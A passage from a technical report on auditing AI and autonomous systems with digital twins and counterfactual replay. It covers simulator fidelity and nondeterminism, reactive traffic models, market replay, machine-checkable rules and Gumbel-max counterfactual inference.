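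*A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews other ways to reduce updates. Some systems send data only when the twin's copy is older than a set limit, or only after a significant change. In others, the twin requests data when its predictions have drifted too far. If a system reports only significant changes, a gap in the log could mean that nothing happened or that a message got lost. A regular signal that the connection is working would let an auditor tell which.

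### Measuring fidelity by aligning traces

To check whether a twin behaves like its target, engineers can run both through the same scenario and compare the records, or *traces*. If they compare the traces moment by moment, a twin that does everything correctly but half a second late will look wrong at almost every moment.

Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin*, solve this with a method biologists use to compare DNA sequences. Each trace is a series of snapshots. An algorithm pairs snapshots from the two traces in order, and it can leave a gap where a snapshot has no counterpart in the other trace. It searches for the pairing with the highest total score, where matches earn points and gaps lose them. Starting a gap loses more points than extending one, so the algorithm tends to group a delay into one long gap instead of scattering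 it through the trace.

Two snapshots match if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Muñoz and colleagues suggest two or three times the accuracy of the measuring instrument. For an elevator whose accelerometer was accurate to 0.05 metres per second squared, they used 0.15. The closer the match, the more points it earns:

points = 1 − (difference ÷ tolerance)

This creates a problem for the elevator, which changes speed only about 10% of the time. During the rest of the trip, both traces show an acceleration near zero, so they match almost perfectly and add a lot to the score. In one test, the algorithm favored these stretches so strongly that it failed to line up two of the four periods of acceleration. The researchers fixed this by giving the near-zero stretches very little weight.

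They then report the share of snapshots that matched and the average and largest differences between matched snapshots. All three are necessary. When they added false movements to the real elevator's trace, the share of matches fell from 94% to 75%, but the differences stayed the same because they cover only matched snapshots. As a rough guide, the researchers treat a share below 90% as unfaithful and one above 95% as well aligned, but they say users must set the thresholds for each application. A detailed commercial simulator of the elevator matched 94% of the snapshots in one run, while a simpler model matched 83% at the same tolerance.

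The method tolerates delays, which can help or hurt an auditor. In an example from Muñoz and colleagues, a simulated crane that moves a little slowly can still show whether the real crane's path crosses an obstacle. But if the question is whether a car braked in time, the delay may determine the answer. In one alignment of the detailed elevator model, 91% of snapshots matched, but the gaps averaged eight snapshots, or 0.8 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 24 metres in that time.

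An auditor checking timing therefore needs to look at the gaps as well as the matches. A long gap at the start may mean that the two clocks disagree or that one system started late, and the auditor can't tell which from the traces alone. *Dynamic time warping*, which *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) discusses as an alternative, needs the same caution because it can stretch one trace to fit the other.

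### Simulators that give different answers each time

Even with exactly the right starting state, a simulator may not produce the same result twice. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which are designed to be fast and smooth, and in a game it doesn't matter if a crash looks slightly different the next time.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested CARLA, the simulator that researchers also used to check driving world models. They ran six short scenarios at a T-junction 1,000 times each, with every car and pedestrian following a fixed route. They wanted each road user's position to vary by no more than 1 centimetre between runs, measured as a standard deviation at the worst moment:

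| Scenario | All runs | Computer load of 75% or less, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Negligible |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Negligible | Negligible |

CARLA met the target only when the computer wasn't too busy and the researchers ignored everything after a collision. Under those conditions, an auditor could use it to study whether a crash happened, but should be wary of using it to work out where the vehicles ended up.

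As with language models, a likely cause is that the order of calculations can change from run to run. The engine's settings for greater determinism made no significant difference.

A few repeats may not be enough to reveal that runs vary. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, an auditor who ran the scenario 100 times would have about a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

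The variation between runs can change the verdict. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a trained driving system. In 31.3% of them, the number or type of safety violations changed between runs. In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way junction. Depending on the run, it passed safely, got stuck, hit the other car, or got stuck and then hit the other car and a motorcyclist.

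The same researchers, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, repeated the exercise with a newer version of CARLA and 220 shorter scenarios. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the result changed between runs in 43.6% of scenarios. The software, scenarios and list of violations were different, so this doesn't show that CARLA has become less reliable. Collisions with other vehicles, which an accident investigator would most want to know about, were among the results that varied most.

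In nearly all the scenarios, the runs diverged within the first few steps, which suggests that the fault lies mainly in how the simulator sets up the scene. That may be possible to fix. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave inconsistent results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The comparison isn't fair, because MetaDrive used different driving software and had no pedestrians, but it shows that simulators needn't vary this much.

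If an auditor replays a crash with earlier braking and the car avoids it, one run proves little, because outcomes can vary randomly between runs. The auditor needs many runs of both the original and the alternative action, as in ReplayRCA. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running the same test in two simulators and prioritizing results on which they agree. This helps catch random variation and quirks of a single simulator, but not a mistake that both simulators share.

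### The Bluebird accuracy framework

Keane and colleagues set out what it would take to show that the Bluebird twin is accurate enough. They use an *assurance case*, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, as safety engineers have done for decades. The broad claim is that the twin has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses", which are to train and test AI controllers by estimating the effects of their instructions.

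Eleven claims support it, in four groups:

| Part of the twin | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. The data are relevant and complete | Coverage of the right airspace, gaps in the radar record, freshness of live data |
| | 2. The data are accurate and intact | Checks for sensor, cleaning and labelling errors, and for duplicate flights |
| Virtual airspace | 3. It represents the data correctly | Software requirements and tests of each component |
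| | 4. Replayed flights match the data | Errors in starting position, wind, aircraft details and instructions |
| | 5. Invented scenarios are realistic | Benchmarks for each language model that writes them, and review by controllers |
| Flight prediction | 6. The copy of the training college's simulator matches the original | Position errors on college exercises |
| | 7. Average predictions match real flights | Errors six seconds ahead and from one instruction to the next, which must be lower than those of the industry's standard model |
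| | 8. The range of predictions matches real variation | Comparisons of simulated and real distributions |
| AI controllers | 9. The connection to the twin is reliable | Checks for lost or altered messages, and delays ideally under six seconds |
| | 10. Their performance is measurable | Records of separation, efficiency and handovers between sectors |
| | 11. People can follow their plans | Logs, displays and review by human controllers |

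The researchers compare the data with the real world, then the replay with the data, then the predictions with the replay. This helps them find where an error comes from, but a good score at one stage doesn't correct an error at an earlier one. For example, the predictions and the replay both use six-second steps, so comparing them can't reveal errors caused by the steps. The researchers have to measure those errors separately, against the original radar data.

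The replay also can't yet represent holding patterns or conditional instructions, such as slowing down 12 miles before a certain point. It treats "fly at this speed or faster" as "fly at exactly this speed". A high average score wouldn't help an auditor whose case depended on one of these instructions.

Keane and colleagues give detailed evidence for only two of the claims. After automatic feedback on its mistakes, GPT-5 met every benchmark for the invented scenarios in which aircraft don't come into conflict. Controllers would still have to judge more complex scenarios by eye.

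The researchers also tested the range of predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s by comparing simulated and real distributions on flights they hadn't used to build the model. The distributions of descent time differed by 31.8 seconds on average. The share of flights that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points between the simulated and real flights. The airspeed distributions differed by an average of 2.7 knots at higher altitudes and 4.5 knots at lower ones.

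It isn't clear whether these results are good enough, because the researchers set no pass mark. They consider whether the distributions look similar and whether the model is improving. The figures also describe flights as a group, while an investigator usually needs to know about one aircraft. The model's training data came from July to September 2019, so its accuracy in other seasons and in today's traffic needs separate evidence.

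The researchers do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Their framework lists the evidence they need. It leaves out safety and security, which would require stricter thresholds, and covers the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form. With live data, a check on recent predictions can show only that the twin was accurate a moment ago. The researchers assume that they can assess the twin separately from the AI controllers that use it, but acknowledge that the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone. How well the controllers perform is a separate question from whether the twin is accurate.

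### How close is close enough

The accuracy a twin needs depends on the audit's question, so no single fidelity score can show that a twin is good enough for every audit. The auditor should set the required accuracy before looking at the twin's results. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a sensible procedure. The user first chooses the quantities that matter and a tolerance for each, and decides which runs will count as failed so that nobody can discard inconvenient runs later. The user then runs the same test at the same time on the twin and the real system, and compares the full distributions of results.

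If the twin doesn't match the recording, engineers need to find out why. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) proposes feeding the twin the recorded values of some inputs while it simulates the others, then changing which inputs come from the recording. If the twin stops matching only when it simulates the wind, the wind model is probably at fault.

At least some of the evidence has to come from outside the simulation. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), which describes a digital twin for planning how robots handle surgical instruments, recommends calibrating the twin against independent physical measurements.

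In the example of the car and the truck, the auditor found that the car could have stopped with 3.75 metres to spare. If the clocks agree to within 0.05 seconds, the car's position could be off by 1.5 metres, which would leave 58.5 metres for braking. The finding then holds only if the car could brake at 7.7 metres per second squared or more. The twin uses 8, so the auditor would need measurements from that car, on a similar road surface, to show that this figure is accurate to within about 0.3. Without them, the auditor can't tell from the replay whether the car could have stopped. If the truck had come into view at 120 metres, braking at 4.4 would have been enough, and even a crude twin could show that the car had room to stop.

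## Would the rest of the world have behaved the same way?

The truck in the last example was stationary, so the auditor only had to work out what the car could do. Most incidents involve other people or systems that might have responded if the audited system had acted differently.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with another 30 metres behind it at the same speed. In the log, neither car brakes. An auditor replays the episode with the front car braking at 4 metres per second squared, while the car behind follows its recorded path. After 3.9 seconds, the recorded car drives through the braking one. Schwall and colleagues found the same kind of false collision when they simulated Waymo's takeovers, and *scenario.center* (2024), which describes a database of recorded traffic, also warns of it.

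In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) call the assumption behind such a replay the *exogenous trace assumption*. The trace is the recording of everything the simulation doesn't model, and the assumption is that the system's actions couldn't have changed it. In a driving replay, recorded rain meets this condition because braking doesn't affect the weather, but the recorded motion of the car behind doesn't, because that car may react to the braking.

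### Why a video player changes the speed it measures

An auditor can see that a replay is wrong when one car passes through another, but in video streaming, which Alomar and colleagues studied, a replay that breaks the assumption gives figures that look reasonable.

A streaming service cuts each video into short chunks and stores every chunk at several levels of quality. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer, and an *adaptive bitrate algorithm* chooses the quality of the next one. A better picture means a larger download, and if the buffer runs out, the video stalls. To test a new algorithm, engineers usually take the recorded throughput (the download speed) from old sessions and calculate how full the buffer would have been, in seconds of video:

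new buffer = max(0, old buffer − chunk size ÷ throughput) + length of chunk

Replaying a video player's decisions against recorded throughput assumes that throughput depends only on the network, but it also depends on what the player requests. A connection starts slowly and speeds up as it tests how much capacity is free, so a small chunk can finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed.

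Suppose a connection averages 2 megabits per second for the first half-second and 8 after that. A 1-megabit chunk arrives in half a second, and the log records a throughput of 2 megabits per second. A 9-megabit chunk would have taken 1.5 seconds, a throughput of 6. If the new algorithm chooses the larger chunk, a replay that uses the recorded throughput will predict a download of 4.5 seconds. With 3 seconds of video in the buffer, the replay will show a 1.5-second stall that would not have happened.

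The same bias appears in data from Puffer, a public streaming site for testing these algorithms. Puffer assigns an algorithm to each session at random, so every algorithm gets the same mix of networks. Even so, sessions using the BBA algorithm had a different range of throughputs from sessions using BOLA2. When Alomar and colleagues simulated BBA on recordings from BOLA2 sessions, the predicted buffer levels looked more like BOLA2's than BBA's. This error is dangerous for an auditor because it makes a new system look like the old one.

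### How CausalSim separates the network from the choice

CausalSim replaces the exogenous trace assumption with a weaker one. The throughput may depend on the player's choice, but the hidden conditions behind it, such as the capacity of the slowest link, may not:

throughput = F(choice of quality, hidden conditions)

next buffer = G(current buffer, throughput, choice of quality)

To replay a session, the software estimates the hidden conditions at each step from the recorded choice and throughput. It then keeps those conditions, substitutes the new algorithm's choice, and calculates what the throughput and buffer would have been.

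Nobody observes the hidden conditions, and each step of the log records the result of only one choice. The randomised trial supplies the missing information. In the simplest case, one algorithm always chooses low quality and another always chooses high quality. Suppose their sessions average 2 and 6 megabits per second. Both groups had the same mix of networks, so the threefold difference must come from the choice. A session that got 1.5 at low quality would therefore have got 4.5 at high quality.

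The trial shows only that the *average* speed is three times higher. The last step, applying that factor to a single session, also assumes that the choice multiplies the speed by the same amount on every network. Alomar and colleagues' full theorem allows more complicated patterns, but it still requires a fairly simple relationship between choices, conditions and throughput, enough sufficiently different algorithms in the trial, and measurements that reveal the hidden conditions. For example, if small chunks always downloaded at 2 megabits per second, on fast and slow networks alike, nobody could tell from a small chunk's speed how fast a large one would have downloaded.

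The working version uses three neural networks and gives up the theorem's guarantee. One estimates the hidden conditions, and another uses them to predict what happens next. The third tries to guess from the estimated conditions which algorithm was running. Since Puffer chose the algorithm at random, the true conditions contain no clue to it, so a successful guess means that the estimate is still mixed up with the algorithm's choices. Training therefore rewards the first network for making the prediction accurate and the guess fail:

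loss = prediction error − κ × guessing error

Here κ sets how much the second goal counts.

The method fails if the action changes the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues give the example of sending a video by a different internet route, which would have different capacity and competing traffic. The method also needs a randomised trial, and new trial data whenever the system changes much.

### CausalSim on real streaming traffic

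The Puffer data covered more than 230,000 sessions and five algorithms between July 2020 and June 2021. Alomar and colleagues left out one algorithm at a time and predicted its results from sessions that had used the others. They did this for three of the five and compared the predicted share of time spent stalled with the real figure:

| Simulator | Error in the predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
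| Ordinary trace replay | 49–68% |
| Neural network trained without hidden conditions | 29–187% |

The neural network in the last row had plenty of data, but it took the recorded throughput as given, so it had the same bias as ordinary replay. CausalSim still ranked two algorithms with similar results in the wrong order.

CausalSim's advantage depended on how much the old and new algorithms differed. In about 30% of comparisons, the plain neural network predicted buffer levels slightly better than CausalSim. In these cases the old and new algorithms made similar choices, and every method did well. As the choices diverged, the errors of the two methods other than CausalSim grew sharply.

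These comparisons are all between groups of sessions, because no real session ran under two algorithms at once. To check individual predictions, CausalSim uses synthetic data, where the true answer can be calculated. Its average error was about 5%, compared with about 10% for the alternatives.

Alomar and colleagues also tested a prediction on live users. An algorithm called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer, and they suspected that its settings were the cause. They used CausalSim to evaluate more than 150 variants of the two algorithms in two days, then deployed one version of BOLA1. Ordinary replay predicted that this version would stall 34% more than BBA, but it stalled about 30% less on the live site.

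BBA stalled 43% more than the new version, compared with the 58% CausalSim had predicted. The mix of users had changed since the original trial, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also deployed only one variant. But CausalSim correctly predicted which algorithm was better, while the other simulator predicted the opposite.

In some systems, ordinary replay makes no sense. Alomar and colleagues simulated a program that assigns jobs to eight servers of different speeds. The time a job took on a slow server can't be reused for a fast one. CausalSim estimated the hidden size of each job and predicted its processing time with a median error of 24%, compared with 124% for the plain neural network. That is a big improvement, but a 24% error could still be too large for an audit of a single decision.

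### Fixed and reactive traffic

Researchers can measure the effect of assuming that other road users would have behaved the same way by running the same driving software in recorded traffic and in traffic that reacts to it. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a public benchmark, nuPlan, with a mode for each. In *non-reactive* mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In *reactive* mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that brings a car towards its preferred speed and slows it as it closes on the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording in both modes because they are hard to model (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024).

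Traffic that only repeats a recording can hide a system's faults as well as create false ones. *SimNet* (2021) compared replay with a reactive traffic model trained on real driving. Cars ran into the back of the tested car 60 times in replay and twice with the reactive model, but the number of times the tested car was too passive rose from 32 to 124. Replay had hidden most of these cases because the neighbouring cars carried on as they had in the recording. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar distortion with newer driving software, where replay raises the total number of collisions but misses some that the software itself causes.

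Replay can often fail when the car departs far enough from the recording. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,636 scenarios in which the car turns, changes lane or changes speed differently from the original. When the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths, the car collided with at least one of them in 83% of scenarios. The researchers selected scenarios that would create conflicts, so this figure doesn't show how often replay fails in ordinary use.

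The choice of traffic model can also change how planners rank. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) compared *planners*, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path, in fixed traffic, IDM traffic and traffic from a learned model called SMART. PlanTF, a planner trained to imitate human drivers, scored 85 out of 100 in fixed traffic, 77 in IDM traffic and 72 in SMART traffic. A basic rule-based planner scored 76, 77 and 77, so it went from 9 points behind PlanTF to 5 ahead. *CaRL* (2025) suggests that PlanTF's drop from 85 to 77 may occur because imitation planners learn from recordings where the traffic never responds to them.

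Even the recorded human driver did worse, falling from 94 to 80 and then 76. The human's movements were the same every time, but they were responses to the real traffic, so they no longer fit once the simulated cars do something else. Replaying only one side of an interaction causes problems whether that side is the driver or the traffic.

Making the traffic reactive doesn't settle the rankings, because they also depend on the traffic model. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used a different learned model on the same set of difficult scenarios, called Test14-hard. Both teams also ran IDM traffic, which makes their results easier to compare:

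| Driver | IDM, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART, Hagedorn and colleagues | IDM, Peng and colleagues | Learned model, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |

The IDM results agree to within about two points, but PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points with one learned model and loses by 6 with the other. Both teams present their traffic as more realistic than IDM. In Peng and colleagues' version, only the vehicles most involved with the tested car react, and the rest follow the recording. This may be why the recorded human does so well there, and perhaps why the planners that imitate humans do too.

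*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested planners in replayed traffic and in seven kinds of reactive traffic, on 1,000 scenarios with a lot of interaction. PDM-Closed scored 21 in replay and 8 to 30 in reactive traffic, with the lowest score among very cautious drivers, who blocked its way. Another planner, trained by driving among copies of itself, scored 59 among those copies, at most 47 in other reactive traffic and 37 in replay. An auditor should therefore ask which traffic model the developers used for training, since a test with the same model will probably overstate how well the software performs.

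### How researchers measure the realism of simulated road users

The best-known test of realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), a traffic model generates 32 possible futures for each recorded scene, and the evaluator calculates how likely the real future was, given those 32. If a car travels at 9 to 11 metres per second in most of them, the model scores well if the real car went at 10 and badly if it went at 16.

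The evaluator repeats this for features of how road users move, interact, and keep to the road, then combines the results with fixed weights. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), staying on the road has five times the weight of distance from the road's edge, and the 2025 version added a feature for running red lights.

Distelzweig and colleagues report scores of 0.41 for random movement, 0.67 for IDM and 0.74 for SMART on their interactive scenarios. The recording itself scores 0.80, the practical maximum, even though it can't respond to anything. A high score therefore can't show that simulated drivers react properly to a car that does something new. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the challenge lets the traffic model control both the tested car and the surrounding traffic. The model can then keep everyone apart by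 coordinating them, which it couldn't do with a real car under test.

In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, the tested car follows a path that the traffic model doesn't control. The researchers count near misses, departures from the road, physically impossible movements and collisions that the other vehicles cause. This tests reactions directly, but it gives better scores to traffic models whose drivers always get out of the way. Real drivers sometimes fail to, so a simulation full of excellent drivers would make a careless manoeuvre look harmless.

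Recordings may also contain too few examples of the reaction an auditor cares about. Li and colleagues used data from real crossings to fit a model of when pedestrians step into the road, based on the gap to the approaching car, how long the person has waited and whether there is a marked crossing. But the recordings rarely showed how people respond to a car that yields, so the researchers had to assume that part of the model. An auditor asking whether a pedestrian would have crossed if the car had yielded would be relying on that assumption.

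### Market replay

Developers of trading software have the same choice between a recording and a model. A stock exchange keeps an *order book*, which lists people's offers to buy and sell, with their prices and quantities. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which sellers offer 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and 200 at $586.10. Someone who buys 400 shares at once takes the first two offers and pays an average of $585.96 per share, which leaves $586.10 as the lowest price on offer.

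*Market replay* feeds a day's recorded orders into a copy of the exchange and adds the new trade. As *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) explains, this can capture the direct effect on the order book, but the other traders' orders don't respond. In a real market, some of those traders would notice the new trade and change their prices.

Balch and colleagues compared the two approaches. For the replay, they used an hour of real orders and ran it 100 times, each time adding a purchase twice the size of the best offer at a different moment. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its original path because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged.

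The interactive simulation had 100 simple traders who placed partly random orders based on their own estimates of the share's value. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it, so any difference came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level. The contrast was the same when the large order was to sell.

The second result better fits existing theories of how large trades move prices. But the researchers don't conclude that the interactive method is superior, because they can't be sure that their artificial traders behave like real ones. Nobody can check a particular case either, because nobody sees how the real market would have moved without the order.

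Later papers check their simulators against the average pattern. During a large purchase, the price typically rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and afterwards it falls part of the way back. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) tests whether its simulated market does this. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) adds a feedback mechanism to produce the pattern. It also warns that a simulator without such effects overstates profits and understates risk. *TradeFM* (2026) reports that prices in its learned market rise after extra purchases and fall after extra sales. This is a weak test, because almost any simulated market that reacts to trades would get the direction right, and a trader's losses depend on the size of the movement.

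Replay assumes that other traders would have behaved the same way. *LOB-Bench* (2025) considers replay adequate for small, infrequent orders. For one product, *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) calls the assumption mild when the tested software accounts for 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%. These are rough judgements rather than measurements, and the software's share was far higher in some periods.

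### Which questions each kind of replay can answer

A replay with fixed surroundings uses what actually happened, but it stops being valid once the system's new action would have affected those surroundings. Letting the surroundings react avoids this problem but relies on someone's model of how they would respond. An auditor can often avoid needing such a model by choosing the question carefully.

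A recording is safe to use until other people could have responded. Even NIEON, Waymo's imaginary driver who never looks away, takes 0.63 seconds to react to an obvious danger. In the example of the two cars, the recorded path of the car behind is therefore valid for at least that long after the front car brakes. That may be long enough to show whether the front car would have missed a child who had just run into the road, but not what would have happened behind it 3.9 seconds later.

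A recording is more reliable when the surroundings would hardly have responded to a different decision. Drivers pay less attention to the car behind them than to the one in front, so a recording is better evidence of whether braking earlier would have prevented a collision with the vehicle ahead than of whether it would have caused one from behind. A large supplier probably wouldn't change its prices because a purchasing agent refused one order, PR-2048. It might if the agent refused every order for a year, so testing that policy requires a model of the supplier. With a chatbot, the recording usually can't be used beyond the first changed reply, because the user's next message depends on that reply.

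When the auditor needs a reactive model, the result should hold in several of them, including some with careless or uncooperative people. As a compromise, Schwall and colleagues modeled the other driver only when paths overlapped. This makes the answer depend less on the model, but it can miss cases where someone would have reacted earlier and caused a different problem.

Sometimes the auditor can calculate how hard another driver would have to brake for the finding to hold. The front car in the example needs 50 metres to stop, and the car behind starts 30 metres further back, so its driver has 80 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond covers 30 metres before braking and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds must brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road. The auditor can say, without choosing a traffic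 model, that the driver behind could have avoided the collision even after a slow response. To say that the driver would have avoided it, the auditor also needs evidence that the driver was watching the road.

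## Was a compliant alternative available?

Once an auditor can estimate how other people would have reacted, the auditor can compare what the system did with what it might have done instead. The comparison is fair only if the system could have taken the other actions at the time. They therefore look for a compliant alternative that would have prevented the harm. It must have been within the rules, feasible with the information and time the system had, and physically possible. For example, a car can't brake harder than its tyres allow, and an agent can't query a tool that is down.

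Finding a compliant alternative shows that the system could have prevented the harm within the rules. It doesn't show that the system broke a rule, because rules usually permit many actions, some safer than others. Finding none can point to a fault in the rules themselves, as when PR-2048 stalled for lack of an authorised manager.

### Turning rules into checks

A search may try thousands of actions, so a program has to decide whether each one is allowed. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write each rule as a function:

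π(A, P, s*, Σ) = probability that the proposed action s* breaks the rule

A is the agent and its registered details, P is the path (everything the agent has done so far on the task), and Σ is a shared record of what the organisation's agents have done. Most rules return only 0 or 1. The same inputs always give the same output, so an auditor can recalculate an old verdict or apply the rule to an action the agent never took.

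The rules differ in how much they need to know:

| Rule | The agent breaks it by | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted hours | Working outside them | Agent |
| Personal data | Opening personal data without an earlier check | Path, action |
| Approval | Acting externally, if it is a high-risk agent, with no human approval on record | Agent, path, action |
| Information barrier | Using data from one side after access to the other | Agent, path, action, shared record |

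Only the rule on hours can be settled before the task starts, because the others depend on what has already happened. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database and then emailing an outsider may be a leak, even though neither step looks wrong alone. Similarly, an agent that may approve orders of up to 100,000 could place two orders of 60,000 with the same supplier in one afternoon. Each order is within the limit, but the combined purchase of 120,000 evades it.

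Changing an early action can make a later one illegal, which complicates the search for a compliant alternative. For example, if the agent skips the budget check to save time, it may be unable to approve anything later. The program therefore has to keep a summary of the path as it searches. For most rules, the summary can be short, recording facts such as whether a person has approved the action and how sensitive the data have been so far.

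Some rules return a value between 0 and 1. One of Kaptein and colleagues' examples divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched by the scale's maximum. An external email sent after reading level-3 data on a five-point scale therefore scores 0.6. Someone has to decide whether 0.6 counts as allowed, preferably before seeing which alternatives that decision would rule out.

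The auditor also needs the rules that were in force when the system made the decision. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for recording them. Each entry specifies an actor, an action, an object and a condition, and whether to allow, deny or escalate the action. The file has a version number, and any exception needs an approver, a reason and a time limit. A program checks the file for errors such as an expiry date before the start date, but it can't check whether the entries state the law correctly.

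Neither proposal solves the problem of rules that call for judgement. A program can look up a speed limit, but not whether a driver took enough care near a school. An auditor can replace such a rule with a precise one, such as a maximum speed for passing a line of cars dropping off children. But an auditor who chooses that speed after the crash will be tempted to pick one that the car exceeded.

### Ruling out hindsight

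In the earlier example, the alert about supplier S-17 was issued at 9:00, but the agent didn't receive it until 14:00, after it had recommended approving PR-2048 at 11:00. If the alert was correct and the part never arrived, a search for the best outcome would find that the agent should have refused the order.

The agent's file contained no warnings. If 100 requests had looked exactly like this one and 97 had turned out well, the agent couldn't have refused only the three bad ones, because nothing it had received set them apart. Refusing all 100 would have prevented three failures but also blocked 97 good orders.

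The auditor should compare decision policies instead of isolated actions. At each decision, an alternative policy may use only information the agent had received by that point, so it must respond identically to cases the agent could not have told apart. Its results therefore include the cases it would have made worse.

A system can also act to find out more. If the agent had requested a fresh copy of the supplier's file at 11:00, it would have seen the 9:00 alert and escalated. "Refresh the file, then apply the rules to whatever it contains" is a fair alternative because following it doesn't require knowing that the alert exists. If the order had to go out by noon, this alternative was available if a refresh took two seconds, but not if it took three hours.

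### Working out what would have happened in one case

Most simulations estimate what usually happens after an action. After an accident, people want to know what would have happened in that case if the system had acted differently, and the record of the accident contains evidence about this. The standard calculation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, infers the hidden conditions from what happened, changes the action, and predicts the result under the same conditions.

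Suppose a car braked from 20 metres per second and took 40 metres to stop. It must have slowed at 5 metres per second squared, which suggests a slippery road. To find out whether braking earlier would have prevented a crash, the auditor keeps this value instead of using the 8 typical of a dry road. CausalSim similarly infers a network's capacity from a recorded download.

The calculation becomes unreliable when chance affects the outcome, because the record may not reveal enough about the hidden conditions. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with a numerical example. In purchasing terms, it could describe two suppliers:

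| Outcome of the order | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 25% | 0% |
| Late | 25% | 25% |
| Damaged | 30% | 25% |
| On time | 20% | 50% |

The agent chose A, and the order was late. What would have happened with B?

One possible model gives each order a hidden number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and divides that range among the outcomes in the sequence listed in the table. With A, numbers from 0.25 to 0.5 mean "late". This order arrived late with A, so its number must be in that range. With B, numbers below 0.25 mean "late" and those from 0.25 to 0.5 mean "damaged", so the order would certainly have arrived damaged.

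Another model is identical except that "on time" comes before "damaged". With B, numbers from 0.25 to 0.75 now mean "on time", so the order would certainly have arrived on time.

Both models reproduce every percentage in the table, so even a randomised trial of the two suppliers couldn't distinguish between the models, just as no data could distinguish between Laudy's two simulators. This problem is separate from unmeasured confounding and remains even when the auditor knows all the averages exactly.

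### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Oberst and Sontag rule out some of the stranger models with an assumption called *counterfactual stability*. Under this assumption, a new action can change the recorded outcome to another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. Switching from A to B leaves the probability of "late" unchanged and lowers that of "damaged", so an order that was late under A would not have been damaged under B. It could still have arrived on time, since that probability rises from 20% to 50%.

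To get a single answer, they use a particular model that satisfies this condition, the *Gumbel-max* model:

outcome = the j with the largest value of log(pⱼ) + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j, and gⱼ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The auditor keeps the random numbers that fit the recorded outcome and replaces A's probabilities with B's. In the example, the order would have had a 77% chance of still being late and a 23% chance of being on time.

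Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish this model from others with the same averages. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that relying on one model can therefore produce wrong explanations. They instead calculate the range of answers across all the models that fit, keeping the stability assumption and adding *monotonicity*. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely under the alternative action, and that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely.

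Applying their formulas to the late order gives these results:

| What the auditor assumes | Late with B | Damaged with B | On time with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the averages | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Stability and monotonicity | 50–100% | 0% | 0–50% |
| The Gumbel-max model | 77% | 0% | 23% |

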